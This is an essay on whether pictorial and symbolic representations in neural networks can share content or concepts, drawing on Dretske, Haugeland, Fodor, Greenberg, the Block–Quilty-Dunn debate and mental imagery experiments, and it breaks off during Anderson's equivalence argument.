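# Can pictorial and symbolic encodings in neural networks express the same concept, and what follows for machine intentionality?

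## What the question asks: content, format, concepts and intentionality

A photograph of a cup of coffee and the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" seem to be about the same thing. A neural network, a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, can take either one as input and answer questions about the cup. This raises two questions that belong partly to machine learning and partly to philosophy. Does the network reach the same concept from the picture as from the words? If it does, would that be a reason to credit the machine with understanding?

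In *Sensation and Perception* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske compared a sentence stating that a cup has coffee in it with a photograph of the cup, to show how much two signals with the same subject can differ. The sentence conveys only that there is some coffee in the cup. The photograph also conveys roughly how much coffee there is, and the cup's shape, size and colour. Dretske said that the sentence carries the fact in digital form and the photograph in analog form, a usage unrelated to computer files. To judge whether the two express the same thing, we have to decide whether a shared subject is enough or the detail must match too. This is harder to decide for a machine, because the relevant signal is a set of internal numbers that nobody can read as a picture or a sentence.

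### The terms

A representation, as the term is used here, is a state of a system that is about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, give the example of a New York subway map. Many things could share the subway's pattern of stops and connections by accident, but the map represents the subway because people can use it to find their way.

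Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely, for any activity inside a network that depends on the input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usages of several fields by four properties: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether later stages can readily process its format, and whether they actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signals that leave the retina, for example, carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before the information is usable. On the loosest usage, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Much disagreement about networks starts with these differences in usage, and I suspect it is wrongly framed as disagreement about machines. An experimenter who can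 read "cup" off a network's internal numbers has found information, perhaps in a usable format, but has not yet shown that the network uses it.

The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it conveys about that thing. Philosophers often specify content by the conditions under which a state would be correct. In an example from Morgan and Piccinini, the content of the belief that Elvis is dead determines that the belief is true when Elvis is dead. Specifying content this way allows for error, which correlation alone does not.

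A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In a paper map, as Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point out in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, the vehicles are the printed shapes and colours, and the type of paper is irrelevant. Different vehicles can carry the same content, and one vehicle can carry different contents in different systems. An experiment in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the distinction matters for machines. It inserted a pattern of internal activity from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Compared with a negative control, Phi-3's output moved measurably towards the neighbourhood of the original input, but the text it then freely generated diverged from the original content. This shows that the transferred vehicle had an effect, but not that its content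 was transferred too, and the paper claims only the effect.

Format is the way a vehicle carries its content, and it determines which operations a system can perform on the vehicle directly. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo compare a photograph of the politician Ursula von der Leyen with a verbal description of her face. The photograph is better for picking her out in a crowd, while the description is better for drawing attention to a small feature. A pictorial format represents a thing through parts and relations that correspond to the thing's own. A symbolic format uses discrete signs that combine by rules and need not resemble what they stand for. These definitions fit public objects such as photographs and sentences, but Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo doubt that categories made for public objects suit the inside of a brain or a computer. A network may well use formats that have no counterpart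 among public objects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Here, a concept is a reusable constituent of thought that classifies things and combines with other constituents. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, illustrates the combining with the generality constraint, which many theorists accept: someone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving, and can think that Anji loves Bryce, can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Being able to classify things is not enough for having a concept of them. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, but a listener can do so without any representation of /r/ that could be used in deliberate thinking. Similarly, a network that separates pictures of cups from other pictures may have no representation of cups that could be used in this way.

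Shea also ties concepts to deliberate conscious thought, while allowing that they might occur in non-conscious processing. The working definition leaves consciousness out, because otherwise nobody could say whether a network has concepts without first settling whether it is conscious.

In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The word has no special connection with intending to act, since beliefs, hopes and hatreds have intentionality as much as intentions do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intentionality*). A state has original intentionality if it is about something by itself, and derived intentionality if it is about something only because someone uses or interprets it that way, as readers do with an encyclopedia. This distinction is disputed. On the approach Dennett and Haugeland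 describe as most promising, even mental representations lack original intentionality.

### How a network holds a state

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token that it learned in training. For images, a common design cuts each image into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values for each pixel, a patch is 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by a learned table of weights to get a new list for the patch. In many models that accept both text and images, a separate image network processes the patches first, and the resulting lists then join the sequence of lists from the text.

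The data then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates the list at every position, partly by mixing in information from other positions. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation vector. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how, in a network that learns to classify images, early layers usually respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

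Representing both pictures and words as lists of numbers does not show that they share content, because researchers can represent share prices and birdsong that way too. A pattern in the numbers, together with how the network uses that pattern, could make two vectors alike in content.

Researchers who look for such patterns call them features. Early work on image networks suggested that single units respond to properties such as red or a vertical edge. Many researchers now think that larger networks spread each feature over many units, so that it corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that "feature" sometimes means the internal component and sometimes the property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is the vehicle and the second is the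 content. To keep them apart, it is best to reserve "feature" for a direction that responds to an identifiable property of the input.

The usual tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on activation vectors from the first. It tries to rebuild each vector *x* as a sum of directions *d*ᵢ, each with its own strength *f*ᵢ:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

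Here *b* is a fixed offset. There are typically many more directions than numbers in *x*, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many of them at once, so only a few strengths are nonzero for any one input. Researchers then inspect the inputs that make a given *f*ᵢ large. If these are nearly all about coffee, they label the direction "coffee". The label is a human interpretation, and the list of directions depends partly on the experimenters' choices. Williams and colleagues note that different settings yield more or fewer features, at finer or coarser grain, and that there is no principled way to choose among them.

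Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's output. The experimenter replaces the activation *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* sets how much of it is added, and observes how the output changes. If adding the "coffee" direction makes the model write about coffee, the direction has a causal effect on the output, which correlation alone could not show. However, a large *α* can also produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary operation.

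### Input, internal state and output

Calling a network "pictorial" is ambiguous, because the word could describe its input, its internal processing or its output. Dretske gives a simple case in which only the input is pictorial. A program compares the image of a letter with a stored template and, if they match exactly, attaches a label, which need not look like the letter. He also warns that his comparison of sensory experience with pictures is not a claim that there are little images in the head. A speedometer needle carries detailed information about a car's speed without being a picture of it.

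The same separation is possible in networks. If a network keeps one vector for each patch, in order, a layer can preserve something of the image's spatial layout. Averaging those vectors into one removes that spatial layout, because no part of the resulting vector is related to another part as the cup's handle is to its rim. The averaged vector may still encode that the handle is on the left. A network can therefore take pictures as input without having picture-like representations inside, and finding out whether a particular network has them requires testing its internal states.

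Likewise, a pictorial output tells us little about whether the system's internal encoding is pictorial. A plotter can draw a circle from three numbers, two for the centre and one for the radius, and an image generator can produce a picture of a cup from a typed request.

### Three standards of sameness

Two states share a referent if they are about the same object or property. This is the easiest standard to meet. The photograph and the sentence meet it, but so do the photograph and the sentence "The cup is chipped", which is not a translation of the photograph.

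Two states carry the same information about something if they leave the same possibilities open. Suppose that the coffee in a cup can be at eight equally likely levels, from empty to full. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" excludes only the empty cup, so it carries log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. A photograph clear enough to fix the level leaves one possibility out of eight, so it carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A more detailed sentence would narrow this gap. Format makes no difference by this standard. Dretske imagines a buzzer that sounds when, and only when, the scene is exactly as a given picture shows it. The buzzer carries exactly the same information as the picture, even though its sound does not depict the scene.

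Two states share a concept if they play the same part in thought. The standard example is Venus. Shea describes Babylonian astronomers who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and did not realise that both referred to Venus. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a woman called Ava can believe that Hesperus (the evening star) is shining without believing that Phosphorus (the morning star) is shining, because she takes them for different planets. Since they are the same planet, no situation makes one belief true and the other false. The two beliefs therefore carry the same information, if information is measured by which possibilities a belief leaves open. They still differ in the evidence that leads Ava to them and in the conclusions she draws from them.

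Two representations can express the same concept while carrying different information. "The cup is half full" and "The cup is chipped" convey different facts but use the same concept of a cup. A photograph nearly always carries more detail than a caption, so requiring equal information would rule out a shared concept before anyone ran an experiment. A better test is whether the state a network reaches from the photograph enters into the same combinations and inferences as the state it reaches from the word. If the word "cup" leads a model to conclude that the object's contents would spill when it is tipped, the photograph should support the same conclusion through the same internal state.

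### Shared content and content of one's own

Whether two states have the same content is a separate question from whether the system has any content of its own. Two copies of an encyclopedia have the same content, but on the traditional view that content comes entirely from the encyclopedia's writers and readers. If two people disagree about everything, their beliefs differ in content, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that the beliefs are their own.

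Landau and Keren argue that evidence of similarity between networks does not even settle what the similar states are about. A state that responds to dogs also responds to the light that dogs reflect, and perhaps to a horse in bad light. Two networks could agree in all these responses even if nothing fixed "dog" as the content. Morgan and Piccinini argue that representations, in a clear sense of the word, also occur in mindless systems such as plants. So even if some further fact gave a machine's states their content, without help from an interpreter, the machine could still lack a mind.

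## Philosophical arguments on whether a picture and a symbol can say the same thing

Some philosophers think pictures and sentences differ in the kind of content they have as well as the amount, so no translation between them is exact. Others think they can share a coarse content and differ only in the detail around it. Dretske's account of analog and digital form is a good place to start because it lets us measure that detail.

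### Forming a concept by discarding detail

Dretske distinguishes digital from analog encoding in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the fact that a thing *s* has a property F in digital form if everything the signal conveys about *s* follows from that fact, as being coloured follows from being red. If the signal conveys anything more specific about *s*, it carries the fact in analog form. The same photograph can carry the fact that coffee is present in analog form and all the information it contains, taken together, in digital form, though only an enormously complex sentence could express all that information.

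A JPEG file stores an image as a string of zeros and ones, so an engineer would call it digital whatever it shows. In Dretske's sense, though, a JPEG of the cup still carries in analog form the information that the cup has coffee in it. Kozak (2021), in *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, gives the similar case of a colour patch, the usual example of an analog representation, which can also take the form of three numbers in the RGB colour model. We therefore can't infer whether a neural network's states are analog in Dretske's sense from the fact that it runs on digital hardware.

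"Carries" also has an exact meaning here. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it with conditional probabilities. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A probability of 0.9 would not do, Dretske argues, because a signal could then carry each of two facts without carrying their conjunction. Information would also leak away in copying: two successive steps, each 91 per cent reliable, can leave a probability below 0.9 at the end. He makes the demand bearable by ignoring some possibilities, such as the spring in a voltmeter suddenly behaving like putty. Trained networks make mistakes at some measurable rate, so anyone who applies the definition to them has to say which inputs count as possible.

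Dretske's main claim is that forming a concept means discarding more specific information. His model is a speedometer connected to a device whose four tones signal when a novice driver should change gear. The pointer can show 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, so it carries about 6.65 bits. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49, a quarter of the possibilities, so it carries 2 bits. A driver cannot tell from this tone whether the car is going 32 miles per hour or 43. The device gives the same output for different speeds, and Dretske thinks all classification and recognition depends on this. A program that passed on everything it received about a printed letter A, including its size and typeface, would not have recognised the letter.

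The pointer still shows the exact speed while the tone sounds. So a system can form a coarse category while keeping the fine detail elsewhere, as long as the state that controls its response leaves that detail out. Similarly, someone who sees a red apple next to an orange and thinks "That is an apple" still sees the red, even though the thought does not represent the apple as red.

However, discarding detail is not enough for having a concept. Dretske says in a note that the gear-change device neither sees nor knows how fast the car is going. It also cannot learn, whereas a child who learns to recognise daffodils acquires a new way of coding information that her eyes were already delivering. Training changes a network's responses in a broadly similar way, so this contrast does not count against networks. The further conditions for a state to be a belief, which belong to Dretske's theory of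 how content is fixed, might count against them.

### One dot in a grid

If a dot is equally likely to be in any cell of an eight-by-eight grid, a picture showing the dot in its cell narrows 64 possibilities to one, so it carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The sentence "The dot is in the upper half" leaves 32 cells open, so it carries log₂(64/32) = 1 bit. No picture of this kind can carry only that one bit, because whoever draws it has to put the dot in a particular cell.

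The table compares the picture with four sentences. Light and dark cells alternate, as on a chessboard, and the dot in the picture is in one of the upper cells.

| Signal | Cells left open | Bits | How it carries "The dot is in the upper half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the dot | 1 | 6 | in analog form |
| Sentence naming the dot's exact cell | 1 | 6 | in analog form |
| "The dot is in the upper half" | 32 | 1 | in digital form |
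| "The dot is on a light cell" | 32 | 1 | not at all |
| "The dot is not in the top left cell" | 63 | 0.02 | not at all |

The second row shows that Dretske's distinction does not separate pictures from sentences. A sentence that names the cell carries the coarse fact in analog form, as the picture does. Sentences differ from pictures in that a speaker can choose to state only the coarse fact.

Suppose a network receives such pictures, and one of its internal states takes one value for all 32 upper cells and another for all 32 lower ones. This state has dropped 5 of the 6 bits. It carries the fact that the dot is in the upper half in digital form, just as the sentence does, even though the network's input was a picture. The state might be the strength of a single feature, while the rest of the activation vector still records the exact cell. The whole vector would then carry the fact in analog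 form, like the pointer, and the feature would carry it in digital form, like the tone. Saying that "the network" has digitised the fact is therefore ambiguous, and an experimenter has to say which state has done so and whether the network's later stages respond to that state.

The case of Klüver's monkeys, which Dretske also discusses, shows that a system can contain information it cannot use. The monkeys learned to choose the larger of two rectangles and kept doing so when the sizes changed. They found it extremely difficult to learn to choose the middle-sized of three rectangles, although chimpanzees can do it. A monkey that can see that A is larger than B and B larger than C must already be receiving the information that B is in the middle. Dretske says that if the monkey never manages to respond to that fact, its limitation is cognitive, not perceptual.

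Whether a picture can convey only the coarse fact depends on how fine its grid is. A picture with two cells, one above the other, could show the dot in the upper cell and carry exactly 1 bit. It would still be pictorial, because its upper part would correspond to the upper part of the scene. Pictures can therefore leave out detail finer than their cells. The sentence "The dot is on a light cell" also carries 1 bit, but no coarser picture can convey the same information, because every larger block of cells contains both light and dark ones. Making a picture coarser also fails to isolate many everyday concepts. For example, two photographs of one cup from different angles can differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of the cup and a photograph of a bowl.

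### The case that format limits content

The dot grid suggests that pictures and sentences differ in how much they convey. Several philosophers have argued that the difference goes deeper.

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) characterised pictures as dense and replete. A system of signs is dense if there is always a third sign between any two, as with the positions of a clock's hands. It is replete if many features of a sign affect what it represents. Pictures are replete because the colour, shape and size of their marks all matter, but a clock is not, because only the position of its hands matters. If Goodman is right, a viewer cannot safely ignore any difference in a picture, however small, whereas a reader can ignore the typeface of a word.

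Density is too strict a test here. A JPEG fails it because it can take only finitely many states, yet it is plainly a picture. Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, calls the condition "arguably far too stringent" for this sort of role. Every state of a network on a digital computer would also fail, and it would be odd if rounding numbers to a fixed length were enough to rule out pictorial states in a machine. Repleteness works better because it comes in degrees and applies to digital pictures.

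Haugeland, in *Representational Genera*, puts languages, logical calculi and programming languages in one family, and pictures, maps and scale models in another. He rejects the common assumption that the two families can have the same contents, such as a picture and a description of the same dog, and differ only in how they represent them. Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, explains why with an example in which neither content includes the other. The sentence "The Earth is round" picks out an object and gives it a property. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background does neither. Its content, without anything the viewer adds, is a pattern of light and dark from some perspective. The sentence does not include that pattern, since it would still be true if the Earth were transparent or as bright as the background, whereas the silhouette would then be wrong.

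Haugeland argues that photographing a printed sentence only records the sentence and does not translate it into a picture. The photograph represents the look of the page, although a reader can recover the sentence's content from it. In his view, real translation takes background knowledge of the world, because someone has to supply content that the original lacks.

How much this proves depends on the meaning of "content". In a footnote that Roth quotes, Haugeland says he uses the word in a non-standard way, to mean the represented object as the representation shows it to be. A commenter on Roth's post replies that a picture and a sentence can share content if the word means the referent, and that Haugeland's thesis makes sense as a claim about two ways of presenting the referent. The commenter's view seems right to me, and it limits what the thesis implies for machines. Haugeland's examples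 are public signs, which correspond to a network's input. Even if a silhouette does not have the content that the Earth is round, a network that has learned from many captioned pictures might supply what is missing, as a knowledgeable person does. Its internal state could then have that content.

Jerry Fodor objects to treating pictures as constituents of thought because of how they divide into parts. According to his picture principle, as Kozak presents it, any piece of a picture represents some part of the scene. A sentence, however, has what Fodor calls a canonical decomposition, a privileged way of dividing it into meaningful parts. "Snow is white" divides into "snow" and "is white", while "snow … white" is not a unit. Concepts have to be reusable in new combinations, and if a picture has no privileged parts, it is unclear what a thinker could reuse.

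The principle is probably false as stated. *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition*, a discussion of Kozak's later work on images, agrees with Kozak that an arbitrary slice of a seventeenth-century portrait of Saint Augustine no longer represents anything. On this view, images have privileged parts and can express more than Fodor allowed. Quilty-Dunn also notes that pictures have a grain below which their parts represent nothing.

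However, Quilty-Dunn's version of the point does not rely on free cutting. In a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt, the part that shows the left side of the collar also shows its shape, texture, shade and position. No part stands for the texture alone, whereas the word "checkered" does. For Quilty-Dunn, the core difference between iconic (picture-like) and discursive (language-like) representations is that only discursive ones break down into parts that can each stand for one property, place or individual. By this criterion, a direction in a network's activation space that stood for coffee, regardless of where the coffee was and how bright it looked, would be discursive even if the network had learned it entirely from photographs.

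Logic creates a further difficulty, which Kozak traces to the philosopher and logician Gottlob Frege. To show that John does not have red hair, you could draw him blond, but that conveys more than the original statement, which would also be true if his hair were black. To express "a red or a green apple", you could draw one of each, but the result looks the same as a picture of "a red and a green apple". General claims are also hard to picture. If some artists are beekeepers and all beekeepers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. You might work this out by imagining an artist who keeps bees and is also a chemist, but the same image fits the conclusion that all artists are chemists, which does not follow.

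In the dot grid, a picture with the dot in the middle carries the information that the dot is not in the top left cell, since it rules that cell out. So pictures can carry negative facts in analog form, but only as part of more specific information. They also contain nothing that works like the word "not", which turns any statement into its denial. A photographic negative of a full cup reverses light and dark, but it does not show that the cup is not full.

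Ludwig Wittgenstein described a different problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick, might look just the same if he were sliding downhill in that position. However detailed the picture is, its lines and colours do not determine which of the two it represents. Kozak finds the same problem in comic strips, where two pictures side by side may show successive moments, a cause and its effect, or two unrelated scenes. Viewers' interpretation determines what the pictures represent. A machine has no inner viewer to interpret its states, so if one of them represents climbing and not sliding, something other than its resemblance to the scene must explain why, such as its causes or the way later stages use it.

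### Conventions, maps and mixed signs

The obvious reply is that people can give pictures a key. If we shade the upper half of the grid and stipulate that the dot is somewhere in the shaded area, the diagram carries exactly 1 bit. Shading the light cells instead expresses the fact that no coarser picture could. Shading every cell except the top left one expresses a negation, that the dot is not in the top left cell. Road signs similarly use a red stroke through a picture of a bicycle.

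A defender of Fodor or Frege can answer that the shading and the stroke are symbols, so these examples show only what pictures can do with the help of symbols. I think this is correct, but it makes the original argument much less worrying when applied to machines, because a network doesn't have to use a single pure format. If a largely pictorial state with a few symbolic elements can express "not" and "or", we can infer little about what the network can represent from the limits of pure pictures.

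Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, gives a precise account of such mixtures. Greenberg locates the difference between iconic and symbolic representation in the rule that links signs to contents, and not in the signs or the contents themselves. His example is a dial with five settings that tells someone how many gallons of water are in a tank. Under one rule, each 45 degrees stands for one gallon:

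content = angle × 1/45 gallons

Under another rule, the two people who use the dial have paired angles and amounts at random, so that 90 degrees means empty, 180 degrees means one gallon, 45 degrees means two, 135 degrees means three and 0 degrees means four. The first rule is iconic because a single formula computes the amount from the angle at every setting. The random pairing is symbolic because it is a list that assigns an arbitrary amount to each angle. Someone who has learned what 0 and 45 degrees mean under the formula can work out what 90 degrees means, but under the list they would have to be told.

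The dial and the five possible contents are the same in both systems. In this case an iconic and a symbolic sign express exactly the same thing, so the general claim that they never can is false. The example also shows that nobody can tell whether a state is iconic from that state alone. To find out whether a network's states are iconic, an experimenter would have to compare many of them with what they represent, and check whether the pattern extends to cases the experimenter did not use to find it.

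Many systems combine symbolic and iconic rules at different levels. In a seating chart, the names are symbolic but their arrangement is iconic. In the shaded grid, grey means "possibly here" by arbitrary convention, but the position of each grey cell corresponds to a position in the scene. Greenberg classifies pictures as always iconic in their arrangement but only sometimes iconic in their smallest elements.

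Networks that take both text and images have a comparable contrast at the input, where text tokens get their vectors from a list and image patches get theirs from one formula. This is only an analogy to Greenberg's theory, because his rules link signs with contents, whereas these link inputs with internal states. The contrast also may not extend to later layers, where the same formulas may transform the vectors from both sources. *On representing information* uses almost the same contrast, between a code defined by a list and one defined by a rule, to define "digital" and "analog", which gives the words a third meaning besides the engineer's and Dretske's.

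Maps are the best-known mixed case. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has defended the idea that some thought is map-like. Maps seem to allow some of the recombination that Fodor found missing in pictures. As Kozak reports the argument, the part of a map that shows London west of Berlin also shows Berlin east of London. He also gives Mohan Matthen's related example that anyone who can imagine a blue circle and a red square can imagine a red circle and a blue square. Kozak objects that such systematic links are not enough, because in thought they go together with compositionality, meaning that the content of the whole depends on the contents of its parts and the rules for combining them.

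The objection is weaker against maps than against photographs. A map-maker can move the symbol for a church from one town to another, and the new map's content depends on what the symbol means and where it is. This is composition, though the rule for combining the parts is spatial rather than grammatical. But an ordinary map has no general way to express "all" or "if". A map-like state in a network could therefore have some properties of thought and lack others, so tests for shared concepts should cover more than one kind of combination.

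Another reply is that a picture and a symbol can share coarse content even when their fine content differs. Dretske says that a picture of an apple and the statement that it is an apple both represent it as an apple, though the picture carries much more information. Christopher Peacocke argued that our experience is more fine-grained than our concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* explains. For example, anyone looking at a paint chart can see differences between shades they have no words for. But a sight and a thought can still agree that something is red. Haugeland would still object that the photograph itself contains only a pattern of light. The answer is to look for the shared content in a later state that has extracted "apple" from the pattern.

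### Whether concepts can belong to perception

The philosophers Ned Block and Jake Quilty-Dunn take opposite sides on whether seeing itself classifies things under concepts or provides something picture-like that thought then has to convert.

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, meaning that it does not take the form of a claim that something is so. Thought need not have any of these properties. Block's view concerns format and kind of state, and he explicitly allows that a perception and a thought can have the same or similar contents. One chapter draws on developmental psychology to argue that infants have colour categories in perception but normally do not use colour concepts. If this is right, a state can respond uniformly to every shade of red without being a concept of red. The state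 that responds to all 32 upper cells might likewise be only a perceptual category.

In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, Toribio argues that it is a mistake to treat a representation's structure and its kind of content as independent. This is a reply to the charge that we cannot infer a special kind of content from the iconic structure of perception. On Toribio's view, a perception and a thought could hardly have the same kind of content if one is iconic and the other discursive.

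Quilty-Dunn holds that perception uses several formats. Some of its outputs are iconic, but when we see separate objects, our visual systems also produce discursive representations of them, in the same format as thought. He holds this partly because it would explain how quickly and easily we form beliefs about what we see, since these representations would not have to be translated first.

Objects are a natural test because pictures seem to represent them badly. If two neighbouring cells of the grid are dark, the picture alone does not show whether they are two dots or one long mark. Fodor argued that iconic representations cannot support object individuation at all. Raftopoulos (2020), in *Object individuation by iconic content*, treats this claim as a challenge to anyone who thinks perception is image-like. In psychology, an "object file" is a temporary record we use to track one object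 while its position or features change. If object files belong to perception and have a discursive format, Quilty-Dunn is right.

In the chapter *Perception is iconic; cognition is discursive*, Block replies that "object file" covers both perceptual representations of objects, which are nonconceptual, and representations in working memory (the store that holds information ready for reasoning), which can be conceptual. He thinks that evidence for a discursive format concerns the representations in working memory. So the two philosophers could agree about much of the data and still disagree about whether the relevant states are outputs of perception or the first products of thought. To decide between them, an experiment has to separate perception from thought, either in time or by their effects. Showing that people classify what they see is not enough.

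Other objections to Block's border concern the format of thought. *Between Perception and Thought* argues that cognition includes representations with the same format as some perceptual ones, so Block's account separates only propositional thought from everything else. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) maintains that much of cognition depends on iconic representations. If they are right, finding a picture-like state in a system does not show that the system is not thinking. Nor does such a state have to be irrational or unconnected to reasons, as the Fregean argument suggests. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, holds that beliefs can be rationally related to perceptions with nonconceptual content.

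The dispute affects where in a machine a shared concept could be. On Quilty-Dunn's view, the image-processing part of a system might by itself produce a state in a format that combines with states from words. If machine vision worked as Block thinks human vision does, a concept could appear only after a further conversion, however well the image-processing part sorted its inputs. But Block's evidence is about actual creatures, and he says he is less certain what follows for robots. The dispute gives no reason to assume that an image network divides up its processing as a person does.

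### What is left for experiments to decide

Even Haugeland's thesis, read as a claim about how things are presented, allows a picture and a sentence to refer to the same thing. Whether a state inside a network refers to anything does not depend on its format.

A picture and a sentence can also carry the same amount of information, since the picture of the dot and the sentence that names its cell carry 6 bits each. But nobody can count the bits in an internal state by reflection alone. An experimenter has to vary the input and record which differences the state preserves.

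Sharing a concept is the hardest standard to meet. The arguments give good reasons to doubt that a purely pictorial state could meet it, since such a state has no separable part for a single property and cannot express only a negation. But a state caused by a picture need not be pictorial. If a network shared the concept of the upper half between pictures and words, each of the 32 pictures and the sentence would produce the same state, or states that played the same role. Combining that state with "not" should lead the network to the lower half, whichever input had produced it. Philosophy gives us a reason to look for this pattern, but whether any network has it is an empirical question.

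## What experiments on human imagery show about format

In the 1970s, psychologists faced a similar problem with people. People asked how many windows their living room has will often picture the room and count. Everyone in the debate accepted that people have this experience, but they disagreed about whether the internal state behind it is built like a picture or like a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that "mental imagery" can mean either the experience or a hypothetical picture-like representation, and that writers often confuse the two.

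### Turning and scanning mental images

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, usually in different orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so subjects could not tell them apart by finding a single distinctive feature. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

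When the shapes were the same, the average response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second when the orientations matched to between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, at 180 degrees. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60 degrees per second. All the subjects said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the findings seemed to raise difficulties for the view of the mind as a digital computer, since they suggested that analog representations play an important part in thinking.

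Turning an object in depth took subjects no longer than turning it in the plane of the page. This counts against the simplest version of the pictorial view, because turning an object in depth changes the lengths and angles of the lines that depict it, while turning a drawing in its own plane does not. So if the subjects rotated anything, it behaved like the solid object rather than the flat drawing.

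Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, studied how people scan an imagined map. Eleven students learned a map of a fictional island until they could draw each of its seven landmarks within 0.64 cm of its true position. With the map out of sight, they pictured it, focused on one landmark and heard a second name. If it named a landmark on the map, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. Average response time increased with the distance between landmarks (r = 0.97 across 21 different distances).

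A list might produce a similar result if landmarks that are further apart also have more entries between them. Kosslyn and colleagues tested this with rows of three letters, separately varying the distance to the target letter and the number of letters in between. Each had its own effect on response time. In another experiment, the students focused on one landmark and then judged as quickly as they could whether a second was on the map, without having to consult the image. The correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09.

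Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images are "quasi-pictorial". They meant that an image represents distances in the same way as the state a person is in when looking at a picture, not that it has a physical length. One result fitted this view less well. When people imagined faces at different sizes, larger images generally took longer to scan, but the times matched neither a doubling of the face's length nor a doubling of its area. Kosslyn and colleagues got a good fit only by averaging the two predictions.

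### Pylyshyn's reply

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered a different explanation in 1981. As Borst and Kosslyn (2008) describe it, people may believe that their eyes take longer to move across longer distances, and this tacit knowledge may guide their responses. The response times would then not be evidence about the format of the underlying state, because the knowledge could be entirely symbolic. People also take longer to mime walking across a large room than a small one, and they don't need a picture of the room to do it.

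The 1978 results only partly resolve this. No subject in the map experiment reported suspecting the hypothesis, but people can use knowledge without being aware of it. The correlation of 0.09 also fits Pylyshyn's view, because those students had no reason to act out a scan. He has more trouble explaining the results from another group, who mentally zoomed in on one landmark until the rest of the map was out of view. The experimenters told these students only to "see" the second landmark before answering. Nobody mentioned scanning, yet the correlation was 0.89. Pylyshyn could still say that they took the instruction to mean they should act as if they were looking.

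Borst and Kosslyn found that the speed at which people scanned a mental image correlated highly with the speed at which they scanned something visible. A general belief that longer distances take longer to scan would not produce this correlation. Subjects would also need tacit knowledge of their own scanning speeds, which is possible but makes the tacit-knowledge explanation more complicated.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal format

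Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could settle the dispute. An experiment tests a format together with the processes that operate on it, so a theorist who changes the format can compensate by changing the processes.

The argument starts with any theory that explains behaviour by pictures in the mind. The theory needs three kinds of process. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal picture. Transformation, *T*, turns one internal picture into another, for example by rotating it. Decoding, *D*, turns the final picture into a response *R*. In the simplest case:

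*R* = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*)))

Now take a rule *f* that turns each internal picture into a symbolic description. The rule must give different descriptions to different pictures, and a computation must be able to run it backwards, which we write *f*⁻¹. With this rule we can build a rival theory that uses descriptions throughout:

*E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*))

*T*\*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)))

*D*\*(*x*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))

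When we combine the three, each *f*⁻¹ cancels an *f*, and the response is again *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). In the rival theory, the system also goes through a matching sequence of internal states. If its steps take as long as the original ones, the theory predicts the same response times. Anderson has to assume that the system can do the conversions fast enough for the steps to take no longer than the originals.

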